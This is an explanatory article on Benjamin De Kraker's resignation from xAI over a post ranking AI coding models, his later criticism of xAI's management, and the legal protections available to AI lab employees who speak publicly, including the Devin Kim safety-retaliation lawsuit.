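# Benjamin De Kraker on xAI, speech by AI lab employees, and AI progress

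## Who is Benjamin De Kraker, and why did he leave xAI?

Benjamin De Kraker (also spelled DeKraker) is an AI developer and commentator who posts on X as @BenjaminDEKR. In early 2025 he worked at xAI, Elon Musk's artificial intelligence company, on the team that supplies human-made training material for its chatbot, Grok. By his account, xAI told him to delete a post ranking AI models for coding or be fired. He says the company's stated reason was that the post mentioned Grok 3, which xAI had not yet released, though Musk had already talked about it in public several times. De Kraker left the post up and resigned in February 2025.

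There is little press coverage of De Kraker's career outside xAI. Al-Sibai's article for the technology site Futurism, *Elon Musk's AI Company Just Sacked an Engineer for Posting*, calls him a "longtime AI dev". By March 2026 he was making AI-powered training aids for the Naval Welding Institute, according to Sherry (2026), whose article in the business magazine *Inc.*, *Elon Musk Admits xAI 'Wasn't Built Right'*, also quotes his later criticism of xAI's management. Nearly everything the public knows about his time at the company comes from his own posts, which reporters quoted. Some of it is easy to check, but the demand that led him to leave is much harder to verify because xAI has never described it.

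### xAI, Grok and the human data team

Musk founded xAI in March 2023 with a team of eleven researchers, according to Wikipedia's *xAI (company)*. "Grok" refers to both xAI's family of AI models and the chatbot that runs on them. At the end of 2024, xAI's revenue was running at about $100 million a year, which is small for a company trying to catch OpenAI and Google, but the company had plenty of capital. Muchai mentions a $6 billion funding round and a very large supercomputer in Memphis, Tennessee, in *Delete or get fired*, a report on the resignation for the news site Cryptopolitan.

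xAI's ownership has changed since De Kraker left. In February 2025 Musk controlled both xAI and X, but they were separate companies, so De Kraker was posting on a platform his employer did not yet own. xAI bought X the following month. In February 2026 SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in what Fortune (2026) described as one of the biggest mergers ever. According to Sherry, the all-stock deal valued xAI at $250 billion.

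A human data team helps teach a chatbot what a good answer looks like. The chatbot first learns from an enormous amount of existing text, which gives it language and a lot of knowledge but teaches it little about answering well. Companies therefore pay people to do tasks such as writing exemplary answers to questions, marking the better of two chatbot answers, and finding mistakes in worked solutions. Engineers train the model on large numbers of these items and keep some back for testing.

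xAI calls these workers "AI tutors", though the usual industry term is data annotators. Muchai, citing internal Slack records, reported that xAI had more than 900 of them at the time of the resignation. Hundreds had joined ahead of the 2024 US presidential election, and the company was planning to hire thousands more, including bilingual workers and specialists in law and the sciences. Al-Sibai later put the number of tutors at about 1,500, including workers and contractors, with a human data management team above them. Bloomberg's *Musk's xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026), citing an internal note from June of that year, says the human data team includes hundreds of experts who train Grok on subjects from finance to science.

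"Member of the human data team" covers a wide range of jobs, and no report gives De Kraker's formal title or the date he joined. Most headline writers called him an "engineer", including in the headlines of Al-Sibai's and Muchai's articles, MSPoweruser's *The irony*, and Windows Central's *Elon Musk says it's "weird" that an xAI engineer was forced to resign* (2025). De Kraker called himself a "low-level employee" in his resignation post and "very low level" in a reply to another user, which the news site TechIssuesToday quoted.

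Both descriptions could be true. He says he spent most of his time at xAI with a team working on one specific feature of Grok, which sounds closer to product development than to annotation. He would not name the feature, because that would be "actual" confidential information. But "low-level" suited his complaint that a large company had gone after somebody unimportant. The title matters mostly for guessing how much he knew about Grok 3's performance or about decisions higher up, and nothing public settles that. Sherry's wording, a former member of the human data team, is the safest.

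### The ranking post

De Kraker published the ranking on February 8, 2025, and Windows Central reproduced it. It opens with "The ranking currently (my opinion), for code" and lists nine models, a few with a short remark in brackets. The table gives the whole list in his order and adds each model's maker.

| Place | Model | Maker | De Kraker's remark |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–3 | ChatGPT o1-pro, o1, o3-mini | OpenAI | "all kind of tied" |
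| 4 | Grok 3 | xAI | "expected, tbd" |
| 5 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | none |
| 6 | DeepSeek | DeepSeek | none |
| 7 | GPT-4o | OpenAI | none |
| 8 | Grok 2 | xAI | none |
| 9 | Gemini 2.0 Pro Series | Google | "might be higher, will probably move up" |

The ranking contains no test scores and no information about Grok 3's size, features or release date. The top three models were OpenAI's "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. They were tied, so Grok 3 could be counted as second or fourth. Muchai treated the three OpenAI models as one place and put Grok 3 second.

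Either way, it was a fairly generous guess. Grok 2, the model then available to xAI's customers, is eighth of nine on the list, so De Kraker expected its successor to pass Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek and GPT-4o. When people took the list as a slight, he made this point himself in a reply that TechIssuesToday quoted: "Beating Claude 3.5 at code would make it very good."

The original label was "expected, tbd", but De Kraker shortened it to "TBD" when he described the post four days later, and several reports followed him. "To be determined" predicts almost nothing, whereas a reader might take "expected", coming from somebody who worked on Grok, as an insider's forecast. De Kraker denied having any such knowledge. He wrote that he did not know how Grok 3 would compare with other leading models, and that it would probably be good at some things and imperfect at others.

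### The demand and the resignation

De Kraker says xAI contacted him within the next four days and told him to delete the post or be fired. He announced his resignation in an X post dated February 12, 2025, which begins "I resigned from xAI tonight." TechIssuesToday printed the full text, which remains the main document in the case.

According to that post, xAI objected only to his acknowledging that Grok 3 existed. He wrote that the company's "official demand" treated even the words "Grok 3 – TBD" as confidential information. He called this absurd because xAI and its chief executive, Elon Musk, had repeatedly acknowledged the model, and he promised to post an xAI blog post, several of Musk's own posts, and video as evidence.

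This part of his account is correct, as Grok 3's existence was already public in February 2025. Al-Sibai noted that Musk had announced Grok 3 on X more than a month earlier, and TechIssuesToday collected a handful of Musk's posts that mention it. That doesn't settle whether an employee may repeat what his employer has made public, and De Kraker conceded in a reply that xAI had the right to make the demand, though he found it ridiculous.

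De Kraker also suspected that xAI was angry that he had not ranked Grok 3 higher. "Maybe. Probably," he wrote. Al-Sibai suggested that xAI may have threatened him because he had been honest about the model's current capabilities. That goes further than the evidence, because De Kraker had said he did not know how good Grok 3 was and so had no inside assessment to share. Another X user, Berk Sozer, suggested that xAI had wanted him to call Grok 3 the best model ever and had made up a reason to suppress the post. De Kraker called this "possible and also ridiculous".

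The timing makes the suspicion understandable. On February 10, two days after the ranking post, Musk and a group of investors offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, and xAI was about to launch Grok 3, which it released on February 17, according to Wikipedia. It probably didn't help xAI to have an employee publicly rank three OpenAI models above the forthcoming Grok. But nobody has produced evidence that this was the reason, and De Kraker presented it as a guess.

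In the rest of the resignation post, De Kraker explains why he didn't just comply. He says he considered deleting the "damn thing", but decided against it because he worried that giving up one mild opinion would make it easier to give up the next. He was disappointed that leaders who "supposedly champion free speech and openness" would threaten somebody over something he had labelled as opinion. He writes, "I'll keep my speech and dignity and get another job, or build one." The tone is more regretful than hostile. He praises his team, hopes the feature they built works well for everyone, and says he still wants Musk and xAI to win.

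Musk replied on X the same day, "That's weird." De Kraker agreed that it was "pretty weird", as Al-Sibai reported, and the exchange seems to have ended there. Al-Sibai found no later development and no sign that Musk had tried to get De Kraker his job back.

Musk didn't say in that reply whether the demand had happened, and he didn't overrule anyone. The natural reading is that he hadn't known about the demand and thought it odd, which would mean that somebody below him had made it. But he posts constantly, and the reply could also be an offhand remark about a matter he hadn't looked into.

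### Errors in the coverage

Several mistakes about the episode are in circulation, and most of them make it either more dramatic or harder to date.

De Kraker resigned from xAI and was not fired. He says that xAI threatened to dismiss him and he left first. Al-Sibai's headline uses "Sacked", although the article says that xAI forced him to resign. MSPoweruser's headline says he was "fired by Elon Musk", but the article's first sentence says that he resigned. There is no evidence that Musk was involved. "Forced to resign", the phrase that Windows Central and Al-Sibai both use, is a fair summary if his account is accurate, although he could have deleted the post and stayed.

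He did not delete the post either. TechIssuesToday opens its report by saying he claimed xAI had forced him to delete it, but later says correctly that he resigned instead of complying.

Sources disagree about when De Kraker resigned. Muchai dates the resignation post to January 12. This is almost certainly a slip for February 12, because the ranking post that caused the trouble did not exist in January, and the same article says Musk bid for OpenAI "on Monday", which was February 10. Some accounts date the departure to 2024, which the dates on both posts rule out. Another report says De Kraker stayed at xAI until March 2025. That conflicts with his February 12 post, which said he had resigned that night, unless the report means the date his employment formally ended.

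### xAI's side

On the day of the resignation post, TechIssuesToday noted that neither xAI nor Musk had made a statement. Musk's two words came afterwards. The later coverage contains no statement from the company about the demand. No report reproduces the demand, names its sender, or quotes a colleague who saw it. De Kraker calls it an "official demand" and quotes from it, which suggests that he had something in writing, but he does not say so.

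The only evidence for the demand is therefore De Kraker's own account. At least five outlets carried the story, and some stated the demand as fact. MSPoweruser, for example, wrote that xAI "demanded he remove the post". All of them relied on the same posts on X, so the number of reports doesn't strengthen the evidence.

There are some reasons to believe him. He described a specific demand within days of receiving it, publicly, on a platform where his former managers could have contradicted him and where the company's owner did reply. He also gave up his job over it, which he would have had little reason to do if nobody had made the demand. xAI's silence is weak evidence either way, since employers often refuse to discuss individual departures. Readers can't determine the company's reasoning from his posts alone. xAI may have had a general rule against employees discussing unreleased models,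 or a previous warning to him may have played a part.

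## What does he say was wrong inside xAI, and do other accounts agree?

On March 12, 2026, thirteen months after De Kraker resigned, Musk wrote on X that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it "from the foundations up". Sherry reported that Musk was responding to news that xAI had just hired two product and engineering leads from Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, to help it catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI. Guodong Zhang, an xAI co-founder, announced the same day that he had left, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026).

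Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) wrote in *Elon Musk admits xAI ‘wasn’t built right’ as only 2 co-founders remain* that nine of the eleven people who founded the company with Musk had already left. The last two, Manuel Kroiss and Ross Nordeen, reportedly left before the end of March, according to The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026).

De Kraker shared Musk's post and added, as Sherry reported, "some of us tried to alert you that there were problems, chief." In further posts he described being reprimanded at xAI, blamed its middle managers, and said he suspected people had hidden the problems from Musk.

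Musk's admission confirms that xAI was in trouble, but not De Kraker's explanation of why. Musk said that xAI's coding tools could not compete with Anthropic's and OpenAI's, as The Next Web reported, and he apologized to the "many talented people" whom xAI had turned down or never interviewed. By apologizing, he conceded that something had gone wrong in how xAI chose people, which is somewhat close to De Kraker's criticism. But none of his posts that reporters quoted mentions middle managers or suppressed ideas.

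Fortune (2026) reported that Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn and an early backer of OpenAI, called xAI "a complete train wreck" on its "third restart". His remark also adds little independent evidence about what went wrong, because he has ties to a competitor and attributed the "train wreck" description to Musk himself.

### The email and the suspended account

De Kraker's most specific claim is about a post asking his followers on X how xAI could improve Grok. He says he woke up the next day to a "threatening email" from his main supervisor. The supervisor told him that he had messed up and was "NEVER to ask for ideas to improve Grok ever again", according to the post that Sherry quoted. He says management also suspended his X account. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Is Dipping Into the Rejected Candidates Pile* adds that, by his account, xAI told him to delete the post.

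As with the demand that led to his resignation, the only evidence for the email is De Kraker's word. Neither article reproduces the email, names the supervisor or includes a response from xAI. He also told the story more than a year after leaving, just after Musk had made criticism of the old xAI respectable. None of this makes the story false, and it is plausible that a supervisor would send an angry email about an employee's posts.

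The suspension is harder to explain because xAI did not yet own X, so its managers would presumably have needed someone there to suspend him. That could have happened, and Gizmodo remarked that the punishment extended from one Musk company to another. X could also have suspended the account for an unrelated reason, and De Kraker connected the two events. The suspension was temporary, since he later announced his resignation on X.

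Neither article dates the episode. If it happened before the ranking post of February 8, 2025, it would help explain why xAI threatened to fire him over such a mild list. His managers would already have reprimanded him for posting about Grok, and they may have seen the ranking as a second offence.

### Middle managers and the "flat structure"

Musk had advertised xAI as having a "flat structure" in which anybody could contribute. According to Gizmodo's summary, De Kraker said this was little more than a marketing pitch and that managers stifled him. "They filled xAI with middle managers and busybodies," he wrote.

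The human data team wasn't flat. In September 2025, seven months after De Kraker left, xAI deactivated the Slack accounts of at least nine senior members of the data annotation team, Al-Sibai reports in *Elon Musk Appears to Now Be Firing the People Behind Grok*, drawing on reporting by Business Insider. One of them supervised the other managers, so the team had at least three levels: the tutors, their managers and the managers' manager.

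However, Business Insider identified only about a dozen people in that managerial team, which oversaw the roughly 1,500 tutors. That is about one manager for every 125 tutors, a thin layer by most companies' standards. The count may have missed team leads and other supervisors, and the ratio may have been different in early 2025. Even so, the numbers support "not flat" much better than "filled with middle managers".

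The September cuts are also a rough test of how much the human data managers contributed to xAI's problems. If they had been a main cause, removing many of them should have helped. Six months later Musk was still saying that the company needed rebuilding. He was still changing the team's leadership in June 2026, when Jack Garabedian, an engineer from SpaceX's satellite-internet business Starlink, replaced Diego Pasini as its head, Bloomberg reported. This is weak evidence, since damage can outlast the people who caused it and De Kraker was complaining about managers across xAI. But it suggests that the problems went beyond the managers closest to his old job.

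Engineers seem to have worked in a different atmosphere. For *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?*, an article in The Verge, Field (2026) interviewed two former staff members who asked for anonymity. One said that the company made many decisions about what to release in a group chat that included all the staff and Musk. The other said that engineers pushed their work straight into the live product, and that for a long time no human reviewed it. These accounts suggest very little bureaucracy, but De Kraker could still be right about his part of the company, because a team that manages hundreds of hourly workers needs schedules, rules and supervisors that a small group of engineers can do without.

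Field's sources do support De Kraker on how xAI treated new ideas. The second said that xAI would not do anything that nobody had done before, and that there was "almost zero risky bet". The first thought xAI was "stuck in the catch-up phase". He also said that leaders disagreed about which features to prioritize and that infighting sometimes stalled progress. These complaints overlap with De Kraker's, but the two men describe a company copying OpenAI, whereas De Kraker describes managers who didn't want suggestions.

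De Kraker also called xAI "one of the most DEI and corporate-y places I've ever worked". DEI stands for diversity, equity and inclusion, and usually refers to corporate programmes with those aims. The coverage includes no example of what he meant, so there is no specific claim to check.

### Was Musk kept in the dark?

De Kraker wrote that he suspected many "foundational problems at xAI were kept hidden from Elon until very recently". He had called himself a "very low level" employee and had been gone for over a year, so he could not have seen what deputies were telling Musk in late 2025.

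The claim is most plausible for the period when De Kraker was there. In early 2025 Musk was working in the Trump administration while running several companies, and he might easily not have heard how a supervisor treated one member of the human data team. A lawsuit by another former employee, Devin Kim, offers a partial parallel. Kim says his supervisor, the co-founder Jimmy Ba, did not follow safety directives Musk had issued, Bloomberg (2026) reported. If that allegation is true, Musk's instructions did not always get past the people directly below him, but it does not show that those people also concealed problems.

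"Until very recently" is much harder to defend. Business Insider's *The pressure is ramping up at Elon Musk's AI startup*, published after the February 2026 merger with SpaceX, says that Musk had been deeply involved in day-to-day operations for six months. He ran a round-the-clock group chat, directed product changes, moved engineers between projects, cut staff on key teams and set up "war rooms" to speed up development. Current and former employees told the outlet that leadership roles had narrowed as a result, and one described a constant "fire drill". Musk could still have missed things, but he had plenty of opportunity to notice that the coding product was weak.

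There is also some tension within De Kraker's own account. If "some of us" tried to alert Musk, then Musk could see at least part of the problem. He had replied to De Kraker's resignation post in February 2025, so he had seen one employee's complaint about xAI's management more than a year before he said the company needed rebuilding.

Both views might be partly right. Field's second source said, "You survive by shutting up and doing what Elon wants." If that is true, employees would have good reason to keep bad news from Musk, even if he was in the chat with them every day. Musk might then have been badly informed, as De Kraker suspects, but largely because of how he ran the company. De Kraker's posts, at least as the press quoted them, blame the people around Musk and not Musk himself.

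### Why the founders left

Another user asked whether the way management ran xAI had led its founders to quit. De Kraker replied, "It was not random."

The reported circumstances vary. *Grok-maker xAI loses another co-founder* says that Igor Babuschkin left in August 2025 to start a venture capital firm focused on AI safety, and that Greg Yang stepped back in January 2026 amid complications from chronic Lyme disease. Business Insider reported that Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba left in February after xAI had narrowed their roles, and The Next Web adds that there were reportedly tensions with Ba over demands to improve the models' performance. Sherry cites a Financial Times report that Zhang told colleagues he was leaving after Musk relieved him of his main duties.

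Some of these people were pushed out. The Sun Daily's *Musk ousts more xAI founders as AI coding effort falters* (2026), summarizing the Financial Times, says that Musk forced out co-founders because he was dissatisfied with the coding division. It also says that "fixers" from SpaceX and Tesla audited the staff and dismissed several employees whose work they judged inadequate. Musk explained the departures at a staff meeting in February by saying that some people suit the early stage of a company better than the later ones.

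De Kraker is probably right that the exits were "not random", since many of them had to do with how xAI was managed. But the reports attribute them mostly to Musk. Insiders blamed burnout and Musk's management style, according to an earlier article in The Next Web. The Daily Beast reported that staff had told the Financial Times that Musk's rivalry with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had made the work more gruelling. The Next Web's article on the last founders' exits calls xAI's problems organisational, which De Kraker would presumably accept, but compares them with the loss of senior staff at Twitter and Tesla under Musk. Several of these articles rely on the same Financial Times reporting, so they are not all independent, but The Verge and Business Insider did their own interviews and describe a similar company.

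### Overwork, and a more favourable view

De Kraker had already criticized xAI for overwork in January 2026, in a post prompted by Yang's departure. This complaint has the best support from other people. Mike Liberatore, xAI's former chief financial officer, left for OpenAI after 102 days of what he called "120+ hour weeks", according to *Grok-maker xAI loses another co-founder*. That would be more than 17 hours every day, so he may have been exaggerating, but he was a named senior executive describing his own job. eWeek's *Elon Musk Rebuilding xAI Amid High Employee Turnover, Founder Departures* also lists extremely heavy workloads among the causes of the company's high turnover, along with an in-office requirement and very lucrative offers from rivals.

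Long hours don't fit especially well with an account of busybodies and corporate culture, though a company can have both. The reports of exhaustion mostly describe Musk's race to catch up with OpenAI, and middle managers hardly appear in them.

Ethan He, an xAI employee, has described the company as an excellent place to work. He and De Kraker both have first-hand knowledge, but he has an obvious reason to speak well of his employer and De Kraker has a grievance. Both could be sincere, since an engineer who enjoys moving fast with enormous computing resources might love the same company that frustrated somebody on the human data team. Business Insider reported that engineers at the Palo Alto headquarters cheered at news of the SpaceX deal, so Ethan He is probably not the only enthusiast. Some former employees also had complaints that weren't specific to xAI. Vahid Kazemi, whom Field quotes,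 wrote that "all AI labs are building the exact same thing, and it's boring."

### Complaints about safety

The most serious accusations by former staff concern safety, and they don't come from De Kraker. The first of Field's anonymous interviewees said, "Safety is a dead org at xAI." He said that xAI had let its safety team go and did little to review its models beyond basic filters for things such as child sexual abuse material. He linked this to Grok's turn toward sexual content, which he said had disillusioned many people at the company. The second said there was "zero safety whatsoever" and that Musk was actively trying to make the model "more unhinged" because he saw safety as a form of censorship. Field noted that the new organization chart Musk shared on X did not mention a safety team. This is consistent with their accounts, although a chart could leave out people who do safety work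 inside other teams.

The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* retells these interviews, but its headline goes further than they support. Two former staff members thought xAI neglected safety, and one said many colleagues were unhappy about it, but neither explained why any particular founder had left.

None of the press coverage of De Kraker's resignation or his 2026 posts quotes him making a safety complaint about xAI. He objected to how managers treated him and to their lack of interest in ideas for improving Grok. He also left a year before The Verge published its interviews with the two men, so he may not have been there for much of what they described. He may have said something about safety at xAI in posts that reporters didn't pick up, but the public record supports counting him only as a critic of its management, not as a third witness to the safety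 failures.

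## What should AI lab employees be free to say in public?

De Kraker's dispute with xAI over the ranking post was about speech, not safety. He set out his argument in the resignation post, and it comes down to four claims:

- Grok 3's existence was already public, so mentioning it gave nothing away.
- He had labelled the ranking as his opinion and Grok 3's place in it as undecided.
- He did keep real secrets, such as the Grok feature he had worked on.
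- Leaders who say they champion free speech should tolerate a post as mild as this one.

The facts about Grok 3 support De Kraker. On January 3, 2025, five weeks before the ranking post, Musk said that Grok 3 had finished pretraining, the main stage of a model's training, with ten times the computing power of Grok 2, according to BitDegree's *xAI Engineer Resigns After Refusing to Delete AI Model Ranking Post*. A competitor could learn much more from that statement than from the words "Grok 3 (expected, tbd)" in De Kraker's post.

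The free speech claim is also stronger than De Kraker made it, because in August 2023 Musk offered on X to pay the legal bills of anyone whose employer had treated them unfairly for posting or liking something there. De Kraker's complaint closely fits that description, and the employer was Musk's own company.

### The case against the post

Some X users took xAI's side. One, quoted by BitDegree, argued that an employee who ranks a competitor above his own company's unreleased product can hurt the launch, the company's reputation and its sales. This objection applies even if the post revealed no secret. Many companies would object if an employee publicly said a rival's product was better shortly before a launch.

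Readers may also give an employee's guess more weight than a stranger's. Labeling the guess "my opinion" doesn't solve this, because somebody who works on Grok might base his opinion on things he has seen at work. De Kraker denied knowing where Grok 3 would rank, which is believable because he had spent most of his time on one feature. But he said so only in his resignation post, four days after the ranking. Until then, the only signs that he was guessing were the words "my opinion" and "expected, tbd".

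A blanket rule against discussing unreleased models also has a practical justification. Suppose xAI let employees guess about a new model as long as they knew nothing about its performance. Employees who had seen the test results would have to keep quiet, so outsiders could learn something from who had stopped guessing. A blanket rule avoids this problem, although it also forbids many harmless posts.

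If De Kraker described xAI's demand accurately, he has a much better case than the company on confidentiality. xAI's case is better on loyalty, though if that was its real concern, it gave him the wrong reason. It could reasonably ask its staff not to rank its next model below OpenAI's, especially if it had told them so in advance, but no report shows whether it had such a rule.

Dismissal still seems too harsh for one line in a list, even if his managers had already reprimanded him for requesting ideas about Grok. There is no evidence that the ranking did any harm. xAI released Grok 3 nine days later, and the quarrel probably brought the post many more readers.

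De Kraker's appeal to free speech is weaker. Someone can want users to post freely on X and still set rules for his own staff, though Musk's 2023 offer made that distinction less clear by siding with employees against their employers. Al-Sibai took the case as more evidence that Musk's "free speech absolutism" rarely holds up in practice. The charge of inconsistency is fair, but it doesn't give De Kraker a right to the job, as he conceded.

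### What US law protects

He was probably correct about that. The First Amendment restricts the government, not private companies, so it would not have stopped xAI from firing him over a post. Most American employees also work "at will", meaning an employer can dismiss them for any reason the law doesn't forbid, or for no reason. xAI therefore didn't need to show that the words "Grok 3" were confidential. A few states give employees more protection. Connecticut, for example, extends First Amendment rights to many private workplaces, within limits.

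Elsewhere, an employee who wants protection needs a specific law that covers what he said. Protection differs greatly between trade secrets, opinions about products and warnings about danger.

Employees have the least freedom to discuss trade secrets. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, information is a trade secret only if its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret and it has economic value because it isn't generally known. The source code for an unreleased model could easily qualify, but the name "Grok 3" could not after Musk had repeatedly posted it. But a confidentiality agreement can cover more than trade secrets, and nobody has published De Kraker's.

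Six months after De Kraker resigned, xAI sued Xuechen Li, a former researcher, accusing him of taking trade secrets with him to join OpenAI. xAI (2025) also accused Li of fraud, breach of contract and violating a California computer-crime law. The company said that Li had confessed in two days of meetings and in a handwritten note, according to Bloomberg Government's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says*. The case differs from De Kraker's because xAI alleges that Li took confidential files, whereas De Kraker had posted an opinion with no technical details.

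Courts don't treat everything an employee knows about his work as a secret either. In June 2026 Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's related suit against OpenAI for the second time, Bloomberg Government reported in *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). She held that asking a new hire to talk about past work isn't the same as encouraging him to steal trade secrets.

An employee who gives an opinion about a product is unlikely to be sued over trade secrets, but he has little protection against being fired for it. The National Labor Relations Act protects most private-sector employees who act together over pay and working conditions, whether or not they belong to a union. But De Kraker posted alone, and he wrote about how well AI models code.

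Even employees who act as a group can lose this protection. In 1953 the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of technicians at a television company in Charlotte, North Carolina, who had handed out leaflets attacking the quality of its broadcasts. The technicians were in a labour dispute with the company, but the leaflets didn't mention it. De Kraker's post was much gentler than the leaflets, but it had even less to do with working conditions. Employees who complained together about 120-hour weeks would have a far better claim, although the Act excludes supervisors.

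California's Labor Code also prevents employers from forbidding staff to disclose their working conditions and from controlling their political activities. A list of coding models doesn't obviously fall under either rule. It is also unclear whether California law applied to De Kraker. xAI has its headquarters in Palo Alto, but the coverage of his resignation doesn't include his work location.

### Warnings about danger

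The law gives more protection to employees who warn of danger, but mostly when they do so privately. Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code forbids employers from retaliating against an employee who reports a suspected legal violation to a government agency, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct it. The employee may be mistaken, but needs reasonable cause to believe that someone has broken a law or regulation.

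This test suits AI poorly, because much of what worries safety researchers isn't illegal. SB 53, California's law on the most advanced AI models, partly fixed the problem in January 2026. It protects certain employees who reasonably believe that a developer's activities pose "a specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the developer has broken no law. A risk counts as catastrophic if, roughly, one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage.

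SB 53's protection against retaliation is still narrow. It covers employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. To be protected, they must report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or a suitable person inside the company, so a post on X would not count. The law would not have protected De Kraker, who resigned more than ten months before it took effect and whose post contained no warning.

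In the best-known warning of 2026, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon announced his resignation on X in September and explained why he feared that AI could end humanity. He told Axios that he had left two months before his equity would have vested and so no longer had anything to gain from Anthropic's valuation (*Scoop*, 2026). His post had over 115 million views by the next day. An employee still at Anthropic put the chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's X is the AI community group chat* (2026).

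Neither man's statement fits SB 53 well, because both addressed the public. If Anthropic had objected to the second employee's estimate, he might have had to argue that it was political activity, which is plausible if he was also calling for regulation. The law therefore gives the weakest protection to public warnings, which are the most useful to people outside the company. One reason for this is that a private report can include secret evidence without revealing it to competitors. But a company or regulator can ignore a private report without the public knowing.

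Contracts can restrict employees further. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticize the company, and that those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Such a promise covers honest opinions as well as secrets. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left because he had lost confidence in OpenAI's approach to safety, refused to sign. Sam Altman apologized. OpenAI dropped the practice and released most former employees from the promise. De Kraker has criticized xAI freely since he left, and nobody has reported that he signed a similar agreement.

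Many employment contracts also send disputes to private arbitration, where the public may never hear about them. In November 2026 a federal appeals court let eight former SpaceX employees keep their case in open court (Law360, *9th Circ. Says SpaceX Firing Fight Can Stay Out Of Arbitration*). The employees say SpaceX fired them for complaining about Musk's sexually charged social media posts. *Sexual harassment claims can trump SpaceX's arbitration clauses* (Holland, 2026) reports that the judges split 2–1. The ruling depended on a federal exception for sexual harassment disputes, so it probably wouldn't help an employee whose complaint was about AI safety or a ranking of AI models.

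### Sulaiman Ghori and Devin Kim

Two later departures from xAI look similar to De Kraker's at first. In January 2026, Sulaiman Ghori, an engineer who had worked at xAI for less than a year, described life inside the company on the podcast *Relentless*. By the following week he had left. IBTimes UK's headline, *The 71-Minute Podcast that Cost an xAI Engineer his Job*, attributes his departure to the interview.

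The timing makes that plausible, but neither Ghori nor xAI publicly gave a reason. It would also matter what xAI had objected to. An engineer talking for 71 minutes can easily mix opinions about his employer with details of unannounced work, and a company has a much better reason to punish him for revealing those details. De Kraker described a specific demand, but Ghori did not, so Ghori's exit is weak evidence of how xAI treats employees who speak in public.

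Far more detail is available about Devin Kim, who never complained publicly while he worked at xAI. His lawyers, Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, filed *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026) in a California court on June 9. Kim joined in April 2024, when xAI had about thirty employees, and built the software platform that its human data operations came to depend on. He says he began complaining in December 2024 that the company was neglecting safety. He warned that Grok might help people make bombs or biological weapons, and later that it treated racial groups differently.

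Kim's supervisor, Ba, told him that "AI safety is useless", according to the complaint. In August 2025 Kim sent a report on discrimination to xAI's legal department. He updated Musk on the project on Friday, September 12, and was preparing a demonstration for the following week. On Monday, Ba told him that the project was "not working out" and fired him.

The timing and Kim's account of the meeting both support his claim of retaliation. He phoned Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, who said there was no basis for firing him. Kim says Hendrycks later told him that Ba had kept changing his explanation. If Hendrycks confirms this under oath, it will be important evidence, though he is not a neutral witness because he co-founded the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that named Kim its president the week before the lawsuit (Claims Journal, *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised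 Safety Concerns*, 2026).

Parts of Kim's own account weaken his claim that xAI fired him for complaining. He had been complaining for nine months before Ba fired him, and in July 2025 he had moved to the safety team full-time, so xAI had tolerated his views for a while. He also says that xAI fired him partly to stop his equity from vesting. That second motive would not necessarily defeat his claim. Under California law, he has to show that his complaints contributed to the dismissal, and xAI must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired him anyway.

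Kim worked in Palo Alto, so unlike De Kraker he can clearly rely on California law. He is suing mainly under section 1102.5 and a related part of the Labor Code, not under SB 53, which took effect more than three months after he lost his job. He therefore needs to tie his safety concerns to existing laws. His lawyers cite a federal ban on teaching people to make weapons when the teacher knows they plan violence, along with consumer protection law and a California policy against discriminatory AI. Kim may find it hard to convince a court that he had reasonable cause to think a chatbot's possible answers broke the weapons law. His claim that xAI misled customers about Grok's safety looks more conventional.

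xAI and SpaceX did not immediately comment on the lawsuit, Claims Journal reported. SpaceX later faced questions about it in New York, where it testified to the City Council on October 16, 2026, after missing an earlier hearing and receiving a subpoena, according to CBS News' *Elon Musk's SpaceX testifies at NYC Council meeting on AI safety* (2026). Kim repeated his allegations at the hearing. Gabriela Castillo Madrid, a government relations manager at SpaceX, said that she did not know about his firing, as Kang (2026), in *xAI Safety*, reported.

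Julie Menin, the Council's speaker, told reporters she believed Castillo Madrid was lying under oath. Kang's report gives no evidence for that, and a manager in government relations might not know why another part of the company had dismissed an engineer a year earlier. As of early December 2026, the press had reported no ruling or settlement in Kim's case, and no court had tried his allegations.

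## What does he say about AI progress and AI safety?

De Kraker has said much less in public about AI safety than Kim has. The press coverage contains no statement from him on when artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people, might arrive. It also does not quote him on AI regulation, the risk of human extinction, or alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their developers intend. He may have discussed these subjects in posts that the press did not cover, but there is no basis for calling him an optimist or a pessimist about any of them.

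His reported remarks mostly describe what products did when he tried them and how they work. This makes his posts easier to check than most commentary on AI progress, but they contain little about where the technology is heading.

### Clawdbot as a set of connected APIs

In January 2026, a free, open-source AI agent called Clawdbot became very popular. An AI agent is a program in which an AI model uses software tools to take actions with little step-by-step instruction. The developer Peter Steinberger had released Clawdbot in November 2025, and he soon renamed it Moltbot and then OpenClaw. People could ask it through WhatsApp and other messaging apps to manage their calendars or summarize their email. *Agents Unleashed*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says that the project drew 2 million visitors within a few days and that Mac Mini computers sold out as hobbyists bought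 them to run their agents.

De Kraker was less excited about Clawdbot. He wrote that it was "not doing anything miraculous" and described it as a set of connected APIs, interfaces that let one program request data or actions from another.

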